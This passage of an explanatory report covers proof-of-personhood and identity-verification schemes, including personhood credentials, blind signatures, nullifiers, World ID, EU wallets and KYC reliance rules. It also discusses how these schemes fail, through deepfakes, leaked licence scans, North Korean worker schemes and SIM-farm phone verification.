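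There is good evidence that people can't recognise AI from a first impression. Porcelli cites a study in which 4,600 participants could not detect personal profiles written by a language model, and the judges in the Turing tests described earlier did no better in conversations of up to fifteen minutes. None of these experiments tested whether people would vouch for a program after months of friendship. Vouching is a bigger commitment than accepting a friend request or guessing in a game, and some people would want to meet first. All these limits now depend on the rate at which people would vouch for an AI they had known for a long time, which is still unknown.

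Some of Ğ1's protection doesn't depend on people having limited attention. Members must wait five days between certifications, however many conversations they automate. Each member is also still capped at 100 certifications, although the calculation for five attackers shows that a cap achieves little if the fakes are close enough to the referents. Members also promise to certify only people they have met or can reach in several ways, but this offers less protection because software can answer emails, chat messages and phone calls. If the promise required a meeting, an attacker would need real people to attend.

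Another option is to accept that some fakes will get in and limit what they can do. Viswanath and colleagues recommend this, and give the example of SumUp, a voting system that tries to count only about one vote per attack edge. An attacker with a million fakes but only one honest friend would get about one vote, though an attacker whose software had befriended 1,000 honest members would get about 1,000.

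## How do personhood credentials carry one check to many sites?

An issuer can limit each person to one credential without knowing who their friends are. It checks each applicant once, using a document or a body scan, turns away anyone it has already enrolled, and gives everyone else a personhood credential that works at many sites. In the simplest version, the credential would be a signed file that Ruth shows at every site. This would be bad for privacy, because sites could compare records to track her, and the issuer could recognise the file too.

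The researchers who proposed personhood credentials under that name in 2024 therefore set two requirements:

- *A limit.* To keep to one credential per person, the issuer checks for earlier enrolments. It also makes credentials expire or asks holders to prove themselves again from time to time, so that a stolen one doesn't work forever.
- *Unlinkable pseudonyms.* A site learns that a visitor holds a valid credential and, if necessary, that the visitor has not already used it there. The issuer doesn't learn where Ruth uses hers, and two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

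The issuer could be a government, company or charity, and could rely on passports, biometrics or a web of trust. A single worldwide issuer would give the most accurate count, but would have great power over people who objected to its methods or couldn't satisfy them. The researchers preferred several issuers, each with its own limit. If the forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, Ruth can have three accounts, far less harmful than a hundred. The forum can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

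The researchers conceded that a holder can still hand a verified account to an AI program, and that sites can still track visitors in other ways. Lost credentials are also a problem, because an issuer that keeps no record of who holds which credential can't tell which one to cancel when Ruth loses her phone. If it gives her another, she may end up with two. Short expiry dates limit the damage, but Ruth has to renew more often.

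### Signing without looking

One way to meet the privacy requirement is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the 1980s for digital payments. The issuer signs a number without seeing it. In a toy version, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

1. Ruth's browser picks a random token, 8, and a random mask, 10. It multiplies the token by the cube of the mask, which gives 8,000, and sends the issuer the remainder, 14.
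2. The issuer checks that Ruth is entitled to a token. It then signs the 14 by raising it to its private power, 7, and returns the remainder, 20.
3. The browser divides 20 by the mask and gets 2, which is the issuer's signature on the token.
4. Ruth shows the forum the token, 8, and the signature, 2. The forum cubes the signature, gets 8, and accepts the token.

The method works because, here, raising a number to the seventh power undoes cubing it. The issuer's signature on the token times the cube of the mask therefore equals its signature on the token multiplied by the mask.

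The issuer has seen only 14 and 20, and the forum has seen only 8 and 2. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the two pairs, because a different browser with token 5 and mask 25 would also have sent 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. They also scramble the token before signing, since in the toy version anyone could pick a signature and cube it to get a matching token.

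### Proving possession

A site can accept a blind-signed token only once, so Ruth needs a new one for each visit. With a zero-knowledge proof, she can use the same credential repeatedly without showing it. She proves to the forum that she knows the private key for one of the public keys on the issuer's list, without revealing anything else.

Another toy example starts with a single key, and all results are remainders after division by 23. Ruth's private key is 9, and her public key is 2⁹, or 6.

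1. Ruth picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³, or 8.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, 5.
3. Ruth multiplies the challenge by her private key and adds her random number, which gives 48. She sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 4. (The powers of 2 repeat after every 11 steps in this arithmetic.)
4. The forum checks that 2⁴ equals 8 × 6⁵. Both leave a remainder of 16, so it accepts.

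Someone without the key could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is easy with 11 possibilities but practically impossible with the much larger numbers used in real systems. The forum learns nothing about the key from the exchange. Anyone could fake a convincing record of it by choosing the challenge and answer first and then working backwards to the opening 8, so the record can't contain anything that only Ruth knew.

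This version still reveals which public key is Ruth's. More elaborate proofs cover the whole list of keys, so the forum learns only that one of them belongs to the visitor. Ruth could then be anyone the issuer has enrolled, which gives her little anonymity if it has enrolled six people and much more if it has enrolled a million.

### Counting without names

The forum can now check that each visitor is on the list, but not whether Ruth has signed up five times. To detect repeat sign-ups, it needs a nullifier, a number that her phone computes from her secret, the forum's identifier and the action, such as "open an account". The same inputs always give the same nullifier, so a second attempt produces a number that the forum already has. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that Ruth's phone computed the nullifier correctly, so she can't invent a new one.

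Suppose that Ruth joins the forum and then buys a concert ticket from a shop that allows one per person:

| Event | What the issuer learns | What the site learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth enrols | Her document or biometric, and that she hadn't enrolled before | Nothing |
| She opens a forum account | Nothing | A member of the list is here, with a nullifier the forum has not seen |
| She tries to open another | Nothing | The nullifier is already in use |
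| She buys a ticket | Nothing | A member of the list is here, with a nullifier unrelated to the forum's |

The forum and the shop can't use the credential to link Ruth's visits, but they could still link them through her internet address, or through her email address if she gives it to both.

A nullifier's inputs determine what it limits. In an example from IPTF, a privacy group at the Ethereum Foundation, a service includes the date to limit each user to one active session a day. If the forum included the date when opening accounts, Ruth could open one every day. If the forum and the shop used the same label instead of their own names, they would receive the same nullifier and could link her visits.

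*Zero-knowledge proofs of identity using electronic passports* describes a simple nullifier made by scrambling the government's signature on a passport. A government that kept its signatures could repeat the calculation and identify the holder. Ruth could prevent this by mixing in a secret number of her own, but then she could choose another number and get a second nullifier.

Some designs split the extra secret among the members of a committee. Ruth's phone blinds an input and sends it to the committee, which transforms it without learning the original. The phone then removes the blinding to get the nullifier. The government can't repeat this on its own, as long as the committee answers only people who prove they hold the credential. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) combines this technique with a registry for detecting duplicates. A registry shared by several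 issuers could stop Ruth from enrolling with more than one, but only if they all use the same permanent identifier for her.

### What people have built

Porcelli lists personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed, though several projects use the same ideas. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines security and privacy and gives constructions that meet those definitions. It combines a personhood credential from a trusted authority with relationship credentials that people issue to each other, as Linux ID does. The authority's credential establishes uniqueness, and the relationship credentials provide evidence of reputation.

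*How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026) describes Humanity, a system in development for the Polkadot blockchain. Its members recognise one another in a recurring game, then use cryptographic proofs to show that they are unique without revealing who they are.

PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, would put anonymous credentials into web browsers. It doesn't check that the user is a person, but relies on the user having something somewhat scarce, such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli points out that an attacker can get these for the same price as an honest user. In the current drafts, the nullifier depends on the credential and the epoch but not on the site, so a browser could either use the credential at only one site per epoch or send the same nullifier to several sites, which could then link the visits.

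### World ID

World, formerly called Worldcoin, runs the largest system of this kind. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, the company developed the first version to give each person its cryptocurrency once without learning anything else about them.

A device called the Orb photographs a newcomer's irises and converts their patterns into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Two scans of the same eye never match exactly, so the system counts the positions where two codes differ. A small number of differences means the person has enrolled before.

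World has to compare each new code with everyone else's. It originally did this on a server run by its developer, Tools for Humanity, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. It later began splitting each code into random-looking parts held by different organisations, which can compare codes jointly without any of them seeing a whole code. Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* reports that World deleted the old collection afterwards. After a 2025 upgrade, whose partners included universities in Germany and South Korea, the system could make up to 50 million comparisons a second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). At that speed, checking a newcomer against 18 million people takes less than half a second if each person requires one comparison.

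Each comparison could also wrongly match the newcomer to somebody else. If, hypothetically, one comparison in a billion gave a false match, World would wrongly turn away about 1.8% of newcomers. At one in a trillion, it would turn away about 0.002%. Each comparison has to be more accurate as the system grows.

In the earlier protocol, which Worldcoin documented for developers, the user's phone generated a private key and published a matching public value on a blockchain. The fourth version, released in April 2026, replaced the single key with an account. Coinlive reports that the account is a record in a public registry and can have several keys, so Ruth can use more than one device, replace a key or cancel a stolen one. She can also name a recovery agent to help if she loses all her keys. This solves much of the lost-phone problem without another iris scan, but a careless recovery agent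 could give Ruth's account to a thief.

Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes the new nullifiers as single-use. According to World ID's technical documentation, *world_id_primitives*, this means that a relying party accepts each nullifier only once. The system derives a nullifier from the user, the relying party and the action, so if Ruth repeats an action on the same site, the site receives the same nullifier and rejects it. Return visits use a separate "session nullifier", which does not guarantee uniqueness, so a forum that counted people by session nullifiers could count Ruth again each time she came back.

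By April 2026, people had used their World credentials 150 million times, or roughly eight times each, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Sites can save users a lot of time by relying on an earlier check. Tinder's head of product said a process that used to take its users half an hour took two minutes with World ID.

### Three levels under one name

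Users can get a World ID by visiting an Orb, submitting a government document or taking a selfie, and each company chooses the level of verification it requires, as Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) explains. World ranks the selfie lowest, the document in the middle and the Orb highest.

A relying party that treats the levels alike gets the protection of the lowest, just as a forum with several issuers gets that of the weakest. Suppose again that bots outnumber humans 100 to 1 and that each check passes 99% of humans. With invented pass rates for bots, the results are:

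| Lowest level accepted | What it examines | Bots that pass | Share of badges held by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | A live face on camera | 10% | 9% |
| Official document | A government-issued ID | 1% | 50% |
| Orb | Irises, compared with all earlier ones | 0.1% | 91% |

The forum also loses some of its ability to count people. A nullifier shows that the same account has not acted twice, and it can work perfectly at every level, but only the enrolment check can ensure that each person has only one account. Faces are harder to tell apart than irises in a large population, and some people have passports from two countries. A selfie may be enough to discourage casual spam, but a site that pays each person or counts their votes would need a stronger check.

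### European wallets and anonymous tokens

European governments already keep records of their residents' identities, so an issuer can use those records instead of scanning anyone. The EU's digital identity wallets, due by December 2026, will hold a signed set of this data. According to a European Commission discussion paper, having that signed set is enough to indicate that someone is human, provided that a rate limit prevents reuse.

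Ruth's wallet can't simply answer every website. Different sites could recognise the same signed data, and only registered organisations may ask a wallet for it. Zero-knowledge proofs would solve the first problem, and one scheme takes under a second on a phone. But the published version reveals at least one piece of personal data, and the EU's reference wallet app doesn't enable it. Porcelli's Clear Human Web therefore uses blind signatures and places a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites:

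1. Once per epoch, Ruth's browser asks the issuer for tokens. Her wallet proves that it holds valid identity data without disclosing her name or other details, and supplies a pseudonym it has created for this issuer.
2. The issuer blindly signs a fixed number of tokens for that pseudonym. This number is its quota.
3. When Ruth visits the forum, her browser spends a token. The forum checks the signature against a public list of issuers' keys and rejects any token it has seen before.
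4. The forum opens a session, so Ruth can keep reading without spending more tokens.
5. The issuer changes its key at the end of the epoch, and the old tokens stop working.

The European Commission's age-verification system works similarly, but only for proving the user's age. Under its specification, sites don't have to register to use it, and Porcelli argues that sites accepting human tokens wouldn't have to register either.

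The forum can misuse a token by presenting it at the ticket shop as its own. This uses up part of Ruth's allowance there but doesn't reveal who she is. Her browser can request tokens that work at only one site, but it then has to contact the issuer just before the visit, which gives the issuer a clue about when she is browsing.

### How many visitors can one person be?

The number of tokens limits how many separate visitors Ruth can appear to be. Porcelli states the limit for one person, one site and one epoch:

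number of visitors ≤ sum of the quotas of all issuers the site accepts

This holds if every accepted issuer is honest and the person has only one pseudonym at each. Suppose that the forum accepts two issuers, one with a quota of 20 tokens and the other with a quota of 10:

| Situation | Calculation | Most visitors Ruth can be |
|---|---|---|
| One pseudonym at each issuer | 20 + 10 | 30 |
| 50 pseudonyms at the first issuer | 50 × 20 + 10 | 1,010 |
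| One issuer ignores its quota | – | No limit |

If the forum ends each session after two hours and allows 60 pages an hour, Ruth or her software can fetch 3,600 pages per epoch with 30 sessions and 121,200 with 1,010 sessions.

The second row shows the effect of the gap in the wallet specifications mentioned earlier. Users can also delete old pseudonyms and create new ones. Ruth would have to present her identity data once for each new pseudonym, which would slow her down but not stop her. The issuer could count her signed identity data instead, but it would have to recognise her each time, which the design is meant to prevent. Counting would also stop working if wallets started using a fresh copy of the data for each request. The European framework's requirements include a pseudonym that limits each person, but the current technical design doesn't support it. A person with two wallets might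 get round that limit too.

Even the first row is too loose for a poll, because Ruth could vote 30 times. Real quotas would probably be higher than 20, since an honest browser spends a token at every site it visits. Porcelli says comments and votes need a separate pseudonym for each site, which would work like a nullifier and let each person appear there only once.

### When the issuer is dishonest

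An issuer can break the system by signing tokens without checking for a wallet, or by signing more than its quota. Every site that accepts the issuer's tokens may then admit programs that no person vouches for, and any number of visitors backed by the same person. A site can't detect these tokens by examining them, because their signatures are valid.

The problem lasts until somebody removes the dishonest issuer's key from the public list, which also cancels its honest users' tokens. Porcelli leaves open who should run the list and how quickly they should be able to remove an issuer. A site can limit its exposure by accepting fewer issuers, but this shuts out people who can't use the remaining ones.

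Ruth's privacy is better protected. The issuer can't recognise the tokens it signed, even with a site's help. It might try to mark Ruth's tokens by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else, but her browser accepts only the key on the public list. Timing can still reveal her identity. If she is the only person to collect tokens at 9:00 and somebody spends one at 9:01, the issuer and the site can make a good guess that it was her. Browsers can reduce this risk by collecting tokens well before they need them.

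### Privacy and exclusion

The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* objects that people can't replace an iris if somebody steals the data, and that offering money for scans pressures poor people. World replies that it has split up the iris codes and deleted the old ones. This reduces the harm from a break-in at any one organisation, but it doesn't address the payments, and users still have to trust the Orb during the scan. Publishing the device's design lets experts look for flaws but doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows it.

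*Some rough impressions of Worldcoin*, a review by a privacy sceptic, found fewer technical red flags than the reviewer had expected. The reviewer also worried about risks from future business decisions, which inspecting today's code can't rule out.

In the European design, a state that acts as issuer would know who collects tokens and how often, but not which sites they visit. It could also cancel a person's identity data, which would stop them from getting more tokens once the epoch ended. Widespread wallets may also tempt sites to ask for more information than they need, such as a name when an anonymous token would be enough. Appelquist and Thomson (2025) warn in *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* that digital identity creates many opportunities for abuse on the web, especially when it involves legal names.

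Each method of enrolment excludes some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and European wallets don't help people who live elsewhere or lack a suitable device. Iris scans can include people without papers, but only if they can reach an Orb. Axios reports that World planned to put one within five to ten minutes of most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, but that does little for people in rural areas. Accepting several kinds of credential and keeping them optional both help. But if a forum gives verified members more prominence, people may take other members less seriously.

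### Who controls the count?

A widely used issuer could decide who gets to take part in much of online life. World has opened its code to inspection, and Worldcoin's *World ID Protocol* says that people can run their own versions of the supporting services or connect to the blockchain directly. This reduces dependence on the company's servers but doesn't give outsiders control over whom the Orb accepts. World also charges apps for proving that users are human, so it has a financial interest in making the check common.

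Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised a different objection in a 2025 essay, *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* ("ZK" is short for zero-knowledge.) He argued that even perfect cryptography can leave people with less practical anonymity than they have now. Many people keep one account under their own name and another for things they would rather not tell their employer. They couldn't keep both if every site allowed only one account per person. A government or employer could also force someone to hand over their secret and use it to find all their accounts.

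Both points have partial replies. A site can allow each person three accounts instead of one, and the nullifiers can keep them separate. Buterin suggested a site could take part in computing its users' pseudonyms, so a user couldn't reveal theirs without the site's help. This would make coercion harder, though a government might be able to compel the site too.

Buterin prefers letting people have several identities but making each additional one harder to get. Ideally, *N* identities would take *N*² units of effort, so two would take 4 and a thousand would take a million. Ordinary people could then have a pseudonym, while a large Sybil attack would be very difficult. No known system follows this formula exactly, but Buterin thought that a mixture of social vouching, government documents and other credentials could come close, provided that no single issuer served nearly everyone. Sites would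 have to keep accepting several issuers to maintain that mixture, even though each additional issuer gives attackers another one to try.

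## What does a KYC check prove to the next service?

Banks have already checked the identities of most adults in rich countries, and a forum that wants another issuer could accept those checks. Governments require these KYC checks for a different purpose, which is to ensure that firms know whose money they handle, can refuse people under sanctions, and can help investigators trace a payment. A bank that has identified Ruth correctly has met that requirement, even if a program then runs her account every day.

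### A remote check, step by step

Suppose Ruth opens her account from home, with her phone. The order varies between banks, but a typical check has five steps:

1. *Document capture.* Ruth photographs her passport, and software reads her name, date of birth and passport number. So far the bank knows only that somebody has a picture of a passport, which supports none of the five claims.
2. *Authenticity tests.* Software looks for signs of editing and checks that the layout and numbers fit together. If the phone can read the passport's chip, the software can also check the government's signature on the data. A pass means that a government probably issued this document to a real person, but not that this person is holding the phone.
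3. *Face match.* Ruth takes a selfie, and software compares it with the passport photograph. A match supports handover, because it connects the applicant to the person named in the document.
4. *Liveness check.* The software tests whether the selfie shows a face that is in front of the camera now. This supports existence. Without it the face match is worth little, since anyone with a photo of Ruth could pass.
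5. *Database and sanctions lookups.* The bank compares Ruth's details with outside records and with its own customer list. Finding no earlier account supports uniqueness, but only at this bank. The bank also searches lists of people under sanctions, which tells it whether it may serve Ruth and supports none of the claims.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for government systems, group similar steps into three stages. The issuer singles out one person in the population it serves, confirms that the evidence is genuine, and checks that it belongs to the applicant. It then ties a login to the new account and sends a notice to a confirmed address. Some issuers also send a code to a confirmed phone number or postal address, according to Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the guidelines. Both measures support handover, because an impostor would also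 have to control the address.

The guidelines have three levels of assurance. Level 1 is meant to limit automated mass enrolment. Level 2 adds protection against targeted attacks, stolen documents and basic forgeries. For level 3, a trained agent must deal with the applicant directly at a site the issuer controls and record a biometric such as a fingerprint. If the bank tells the forum only that it has "identified this customer", the forum can't tell which of these levels the check resembled.

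None of the steps shows that the person who passed the check is the one using the account now, or that they are acting for themselves. The bank monitors payments afterwards, but a program that paid Ruth's usual bills from her usual phone would give it little reason to ask questions. World sees a market here. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company launched tools that offer banks its own proof that a customer is human.

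### The rules for relying on another firm

Financial firms can rely on a customer check that another firm has made instead of repeating it. The international standard, Recommendation 17 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, lets countries permit such reliance. Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020) notes that the firm relied on must itself be supervised. The relying firm has to obtain the customer's details at once and make sure it can get copies of the documents on request. It also remains ultimately responsible for the check.

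Reliance in this sense differs from outsourcing. A second bank that relies on Ruth's bank accepts a check that Ruth's bank made for its own purposes and in its own way. If Ruth's bank instead hires a contractor to match faces, the contractor follows the bank's procedures and the check is still the bank's own.

The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, has more detailed rules:

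- The firm relied on must follow the same rules on customer checks and record-keeping, or equivalent ones abroad, and a supervisor must oversee it.
- On request, it must supply copies of the information it collected and the documents or other sources it used, within five working days.
- The two firms must set the terms for this in a written agreement, unless they belong to the same group.
- The relying firm remains responsible for meeting the requirements.

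A firm may legally rely on another firm to identify a customer and any owners behind the customer, and to find out what the account is for. That evidence only covers the time of enrolment, and each firm must still monitor its own customers' accounts afterwards.

Neither Recommendation 17 nor the regulation's articles on reliance expressly addresses whether a third bank could rely on the second, which had relied on Ruth's bank. The duty to supply evidence complicates such a chain, because the second bank can hand over copies of Ruth's documents only if it has obtained them from Ruth's bank. If it has, the third bank can inspect the original evidence, as Jøsang recommended. Otherwise, the third bank is responsible for a check whose evidence it may be unable to produce. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must issue guidelines on acceptable reliance by 10 July 2027, and these may settle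 the question.

NIST's guidelines allow one identity check to build on another, but they grade the evidence from the earlier check. Evidence from a bank that had to identify its customers, or from a phone company's procedure for opening an account, counts as "fair", the lowest of three grades. The new issuer must still confirm the details against a credible source and connect the evidence to the applicant. To count as "strong", evidence must also include a facial image or other biometric and come from an organisation that follows written procedures under regular outside oversight.

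The guidelines also cover federation, in which one organisation handles the login and sends another a signed statement about it. With federation, the forum would learn how strict Ruth's original identity check was and that somebody had just logged in to her account. The login is some evidence that the account is in current use, which an old KYC result can't provide, but a thief with Ruth's login would produce the same statement.

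The forum in Ruth's chain has almost none of the protection that the financial rules give a bank. It isn't a financial firm, so it has no legal right to see her documents within five days and no supervisor who checks how it relies on others. It probably has no contract with the bank either, since it deals with the wallet company. The bank may have complied with every rule that applies to it even if Ruth's badge turns out to belong to a bot.

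### Fake faces and fake cameras

A remote check takes place on a device that the issuer doesn't control. This leaves two ways to fake a face, which NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* distinguishes. In a *presentation attack*, the camera works normally but someone puts a photo, a recording or a mask in front of it. In an *injection attack*, someone tampers with the camera or the data stream to feed the software a forged video. A liveness check that catches every mask could still accept an injected video, because the forged face may blink and turn like a real one.

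When no agent watches a level 2 remote check live, NIST requires the issuer to detect presentation attacks and analyse images for signs of AI generation, according to iProov (2025), a company that sells such checks. This requirement doesn't show how many forgeries the software detects.

Independent tests have found weaknesses in the software that detects fakes. In 2023 NIST tested 82 programs, from 45 developers, that look for presentation attacks in ordinary photos and videos. Some developers' programs caught two or three of the nine kinds of attack NIST tried, but none caught them all. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, used fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored about 50% lower on its videos than on older test sets, and about 45% lower on its images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic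 analysts.

Neither study tested a complete KYC check. A bank can also ask the applicant to move, examine the phone as well as the picture, and send doubtful cases to an employee, so fakes should pass less often than these results suggest. But the tools for making fakes have improved since both tests. Most firms that publish figures on injected video sell protection against it, and a bank that knows its own failure rate has good reason not to publish it.

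The forum may also overestimate how well the steps work together. Suppose the authenticity tests stop 95% of forged documents and the liveness check stops 90% of synthetic faces. If the two work independently, 0.5% of attackers get past both. If 99% of humans pass, the likelihood ratio is 198, which raises the forum's starting figure of 60% human to 99.7%. But an attacker with a clear scan of somebody's genuine licence doesn't need to forge a document, and can make the synthetic face from the photograph in the scan. If every attacker has such a scan and the authenticity tests accept it, 10% get through. The ratio falls to 9.9 and the forum's figure to about 94%, so about one badge in 16 goes to a bot instead of one in 300.

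### 170 million scans for sale

In late August 2026, a service called Nexus advertised scans of identity documents from more than 170 million people in North America for sale on a Russian cybercrime forum. Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* that the service listed more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel or foreign documents and 579,000 medical cards. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records, so the sellers do not seem to have invented the total.

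The sellers had offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample. Its images carried a date in June 2025, when Krebs had flown to a family funeral and rented a car from Hertz. His mother had shown her licence at the same counter, and her scan was made a few seconds apart from his. She was one of nine friends and relatives Krebs found when he searched the database with their permission. All had travelled on or close to the dates on their images. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher also in the database, hadn't rented a car but had shown his licence at a Las Vegas cannabis shop that used the identity-checking company IDScan.net. This suggested that IDScan was the source.

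IDScan confirmed a breach of its cloud storage in a notice dated 4 September. The company had told search engines not to index the page (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). The size of the breach is still disputed. In a filing on 17 September, IDScan estimated that it affected 13 to 15 million people and that intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A filing reported later that month gave a figure of 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*).

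These figures are hard to reconcile with 153 million licences. Some people will appear more than once, because each visit to a shop or rental desk can create a new scan, but explaining the difference this way would take about twelve scans per person. The company called its estimate preliminary, did not explain it, and had not seen the whole collection, which was available only for payment. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, much longer than IDScan's five months. The date on Krebs's scan doesn't show who is right, since an intruder in 2026 could have copied a file from 2025.

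Even the lower figure is large enough to matter to a bank. A sharp picture of a genuine licence, with a matching name and number, used to suggest that the sender had the licence. Now the picture may have come from Nexus, or from somebody who bought it there before the site disappeared. Some records also included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features that an ordinary photo doesn't. A passport chip is a better defence because it holds data signed by the government, which a photograph doesn't contain, but most American driving licences have no chip.

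The breach is also a reason to rely on earlier checks, because every firm that makes its own check may keep another copy of the document. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that Krebs has since found more than two dozen identity-checking companies that store scans, often by default, and that their clients often have to pay extra to prevent this. The car rental desk would have had no scan to lose if it could have accepted a signed statement from the driver's bank.

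### Personal data as a password

A service can also check someone's identity correctly and then misuse the result. In late July 2026, nearly 500 American users of Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, lost control of their accounts. Torpey (2026), in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. When someone tried to open a new account with an existing customer's personal details, such as a stolen Social Security number, the site reportedly logged them into that customer's account, with access to any linked bank accounts and debit cards.

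Polymarket hasn't published an explanation. Its software may have searched for earlier accounts, as the fifth step of a KYC check does, and treated the applicant as a returning customer when it found a match. The match would have been correct as a test of uniqueness, because the person named in the application already had an account. But it would have been no evidence that the applicant was that person, and millions of people's details are on sale to anyone who wants to apply in their name.

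A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that the total stolen was small. One user said that $5,783.51 had gone to an unknown debit card and Polymarket had credited $25 in return. The company said it would cover customers' losses.

Polymarket's troubles earlier in the year also show how quickly the share of fraudsters among a service's users can change. In February the payment company Checkout.com warned that thieves were linking stolen cards to thousands of new American accounts. At one point it was rejecting as fraudulent more than 80% of the deposits it handled, against an industry norm of about 1%. Rates had returned to normal by May, after Polymarket limited the number of cards per account and hired an anti-fraud firm. A new Polymarket account was therefore probably much weaker evidence of a genuine customer in February than in May, although the share of fraudulent deposits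 isn't the same as the share of fraudulent customers.

### How a North Korean programmer gets hired

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad, where they use other people's identities to earn money for a government under sanctions. Many applied to American companies as Americans. Their applications passed through a chain of checks in which each link could report something true:

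| Link | What it can truthfully report | What the next party concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | An American with this name exists | The applicant is that American |
| Background check | The person with this name has a clean record | The applicant has a clean record |
| Staffing agency | This worker has passed a background check | The agency knows who the worker is |
| Employer | The work comes from a company laptop at an American address | The employee is at that address |

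In July 2024, KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff in computer security, described how it had hired one of these workers. It held four video interviews, and the background check found no problem because the worker was using a real American's stolen identity. The photograph on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception after the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

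The laptop had gone to an American address, where an accomplice kept it running so that a worker overseas could control it. The US Justice Department prosecuted an Arizona resident who hosted dozens of such machines. According to the department, that scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Each identity was used at more than four businesses on average, but each employer saw only its own employee. Even a shared register of names might not have helped much, because many honest contractors also have several clients.

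A staffing agency adds a check only if it is honest. In November 2025 the owner of one agency pleaded guilty to supplying American companies with supposedly certified IT workers while knowing that the workers were abroad and using false identities. The companies relied on the agency instead of doing their own checks, and any copy of a worker's papers they asked for would have come from the person deceiving them.

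A stricter check at hiring would probably catch many workers with stolen identities. An employer could meet the applicant, read the chip in a passport, and compare the face with the document. But these checks wouldn't help when the owner of the identity cooperates. In a Maryland case, part of the Justice Department's campaign against these schemes, an American citizen got jobs at at least 13 companies, which paid more than $970,000 for work that others did. One company's chief executive checked the applicant's driving licence and passport during a video interview, and both the documents and the face were genuine. The company then assigned the new employee to a Federal Aviation Administration contract, while somebody in Shenyang, China, did the programming.

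The applicants and workers in these cases would have passed a test of humanness at every stage, because they were all human. The employers were wrong about which human they were dealing with, and in Maryland about whether the person they had checked was acting alone. To discover this, an employer has to keep checking after the hire, for example with unannounced video calls in which the employee explains recent work. That takes effort from managers who may be happy with the code they are getting.

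### What a phone number costs

Many services use a much weaker check than KYC. They text a code to a phone number and accept anyone who types it in. A correct code shows only that the visitor could read one message sent to that number. It doesn't show that the visitor is the person the phone company identified, even in the many countries where phone companies must identify their customers.

Access to that message is for sale. Firms known as SIM farms operate large numbers of SIM cards and use them to mass-produce fake accounts for scammers and bots. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built an index of this market, which they introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). It tracks the daily price of a text-message verification in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index puts the typical price at about 50 cents. The Star's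 *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages for individual platforms, from which the cost of a large operation follows:

| Platform | Average price of one verification | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $8,900 |
| Amazon | $0.12 | $1,200 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $1,100 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 | $800 |

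Phone verification costs more for WhatsApp and Telegram, and The Star notes that other users can see phone numbers on both. Buyers may therefore need a number from a plausible country, while the cheapest foreign SIM is enough for Facebook.

At ten cents each, a thousand phone verifications cost $100, at least twenty times the price of a thousand solved CAPTCHAs. That is enough to discourage someone whose fake accounts earn a few cents each before the platform closes them. If each account is worth a dollar, the operator will pay, nearly every bot will pass, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. A phone check can therefore be decent evidence of humanness on a site where accounts are worth little, but almost no evidence in an online vote with something at stake. Verifying the accounts for ten thousand fake votes would cost about $1,000 at the price for X.

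The price covers only registration. If a platform later sends another code to the same number, it may lock out a buyer who no longer has access to that number. Closing accounts quickly makes the operator pay again. Both measures also burden honest users, who change their numbers and lose their phones too.

NIST's "fair" grade for phone accounts applies to a phone company's formal procedure for opening an account. The evidence has to include the customer's name and details that the issuer can confirm elsewhere, so the grade doesn't mean that NIST accepts a text message as proof of identity. A service that only sends a code skips this procedure and relies on the phone company's check without seeing the result.

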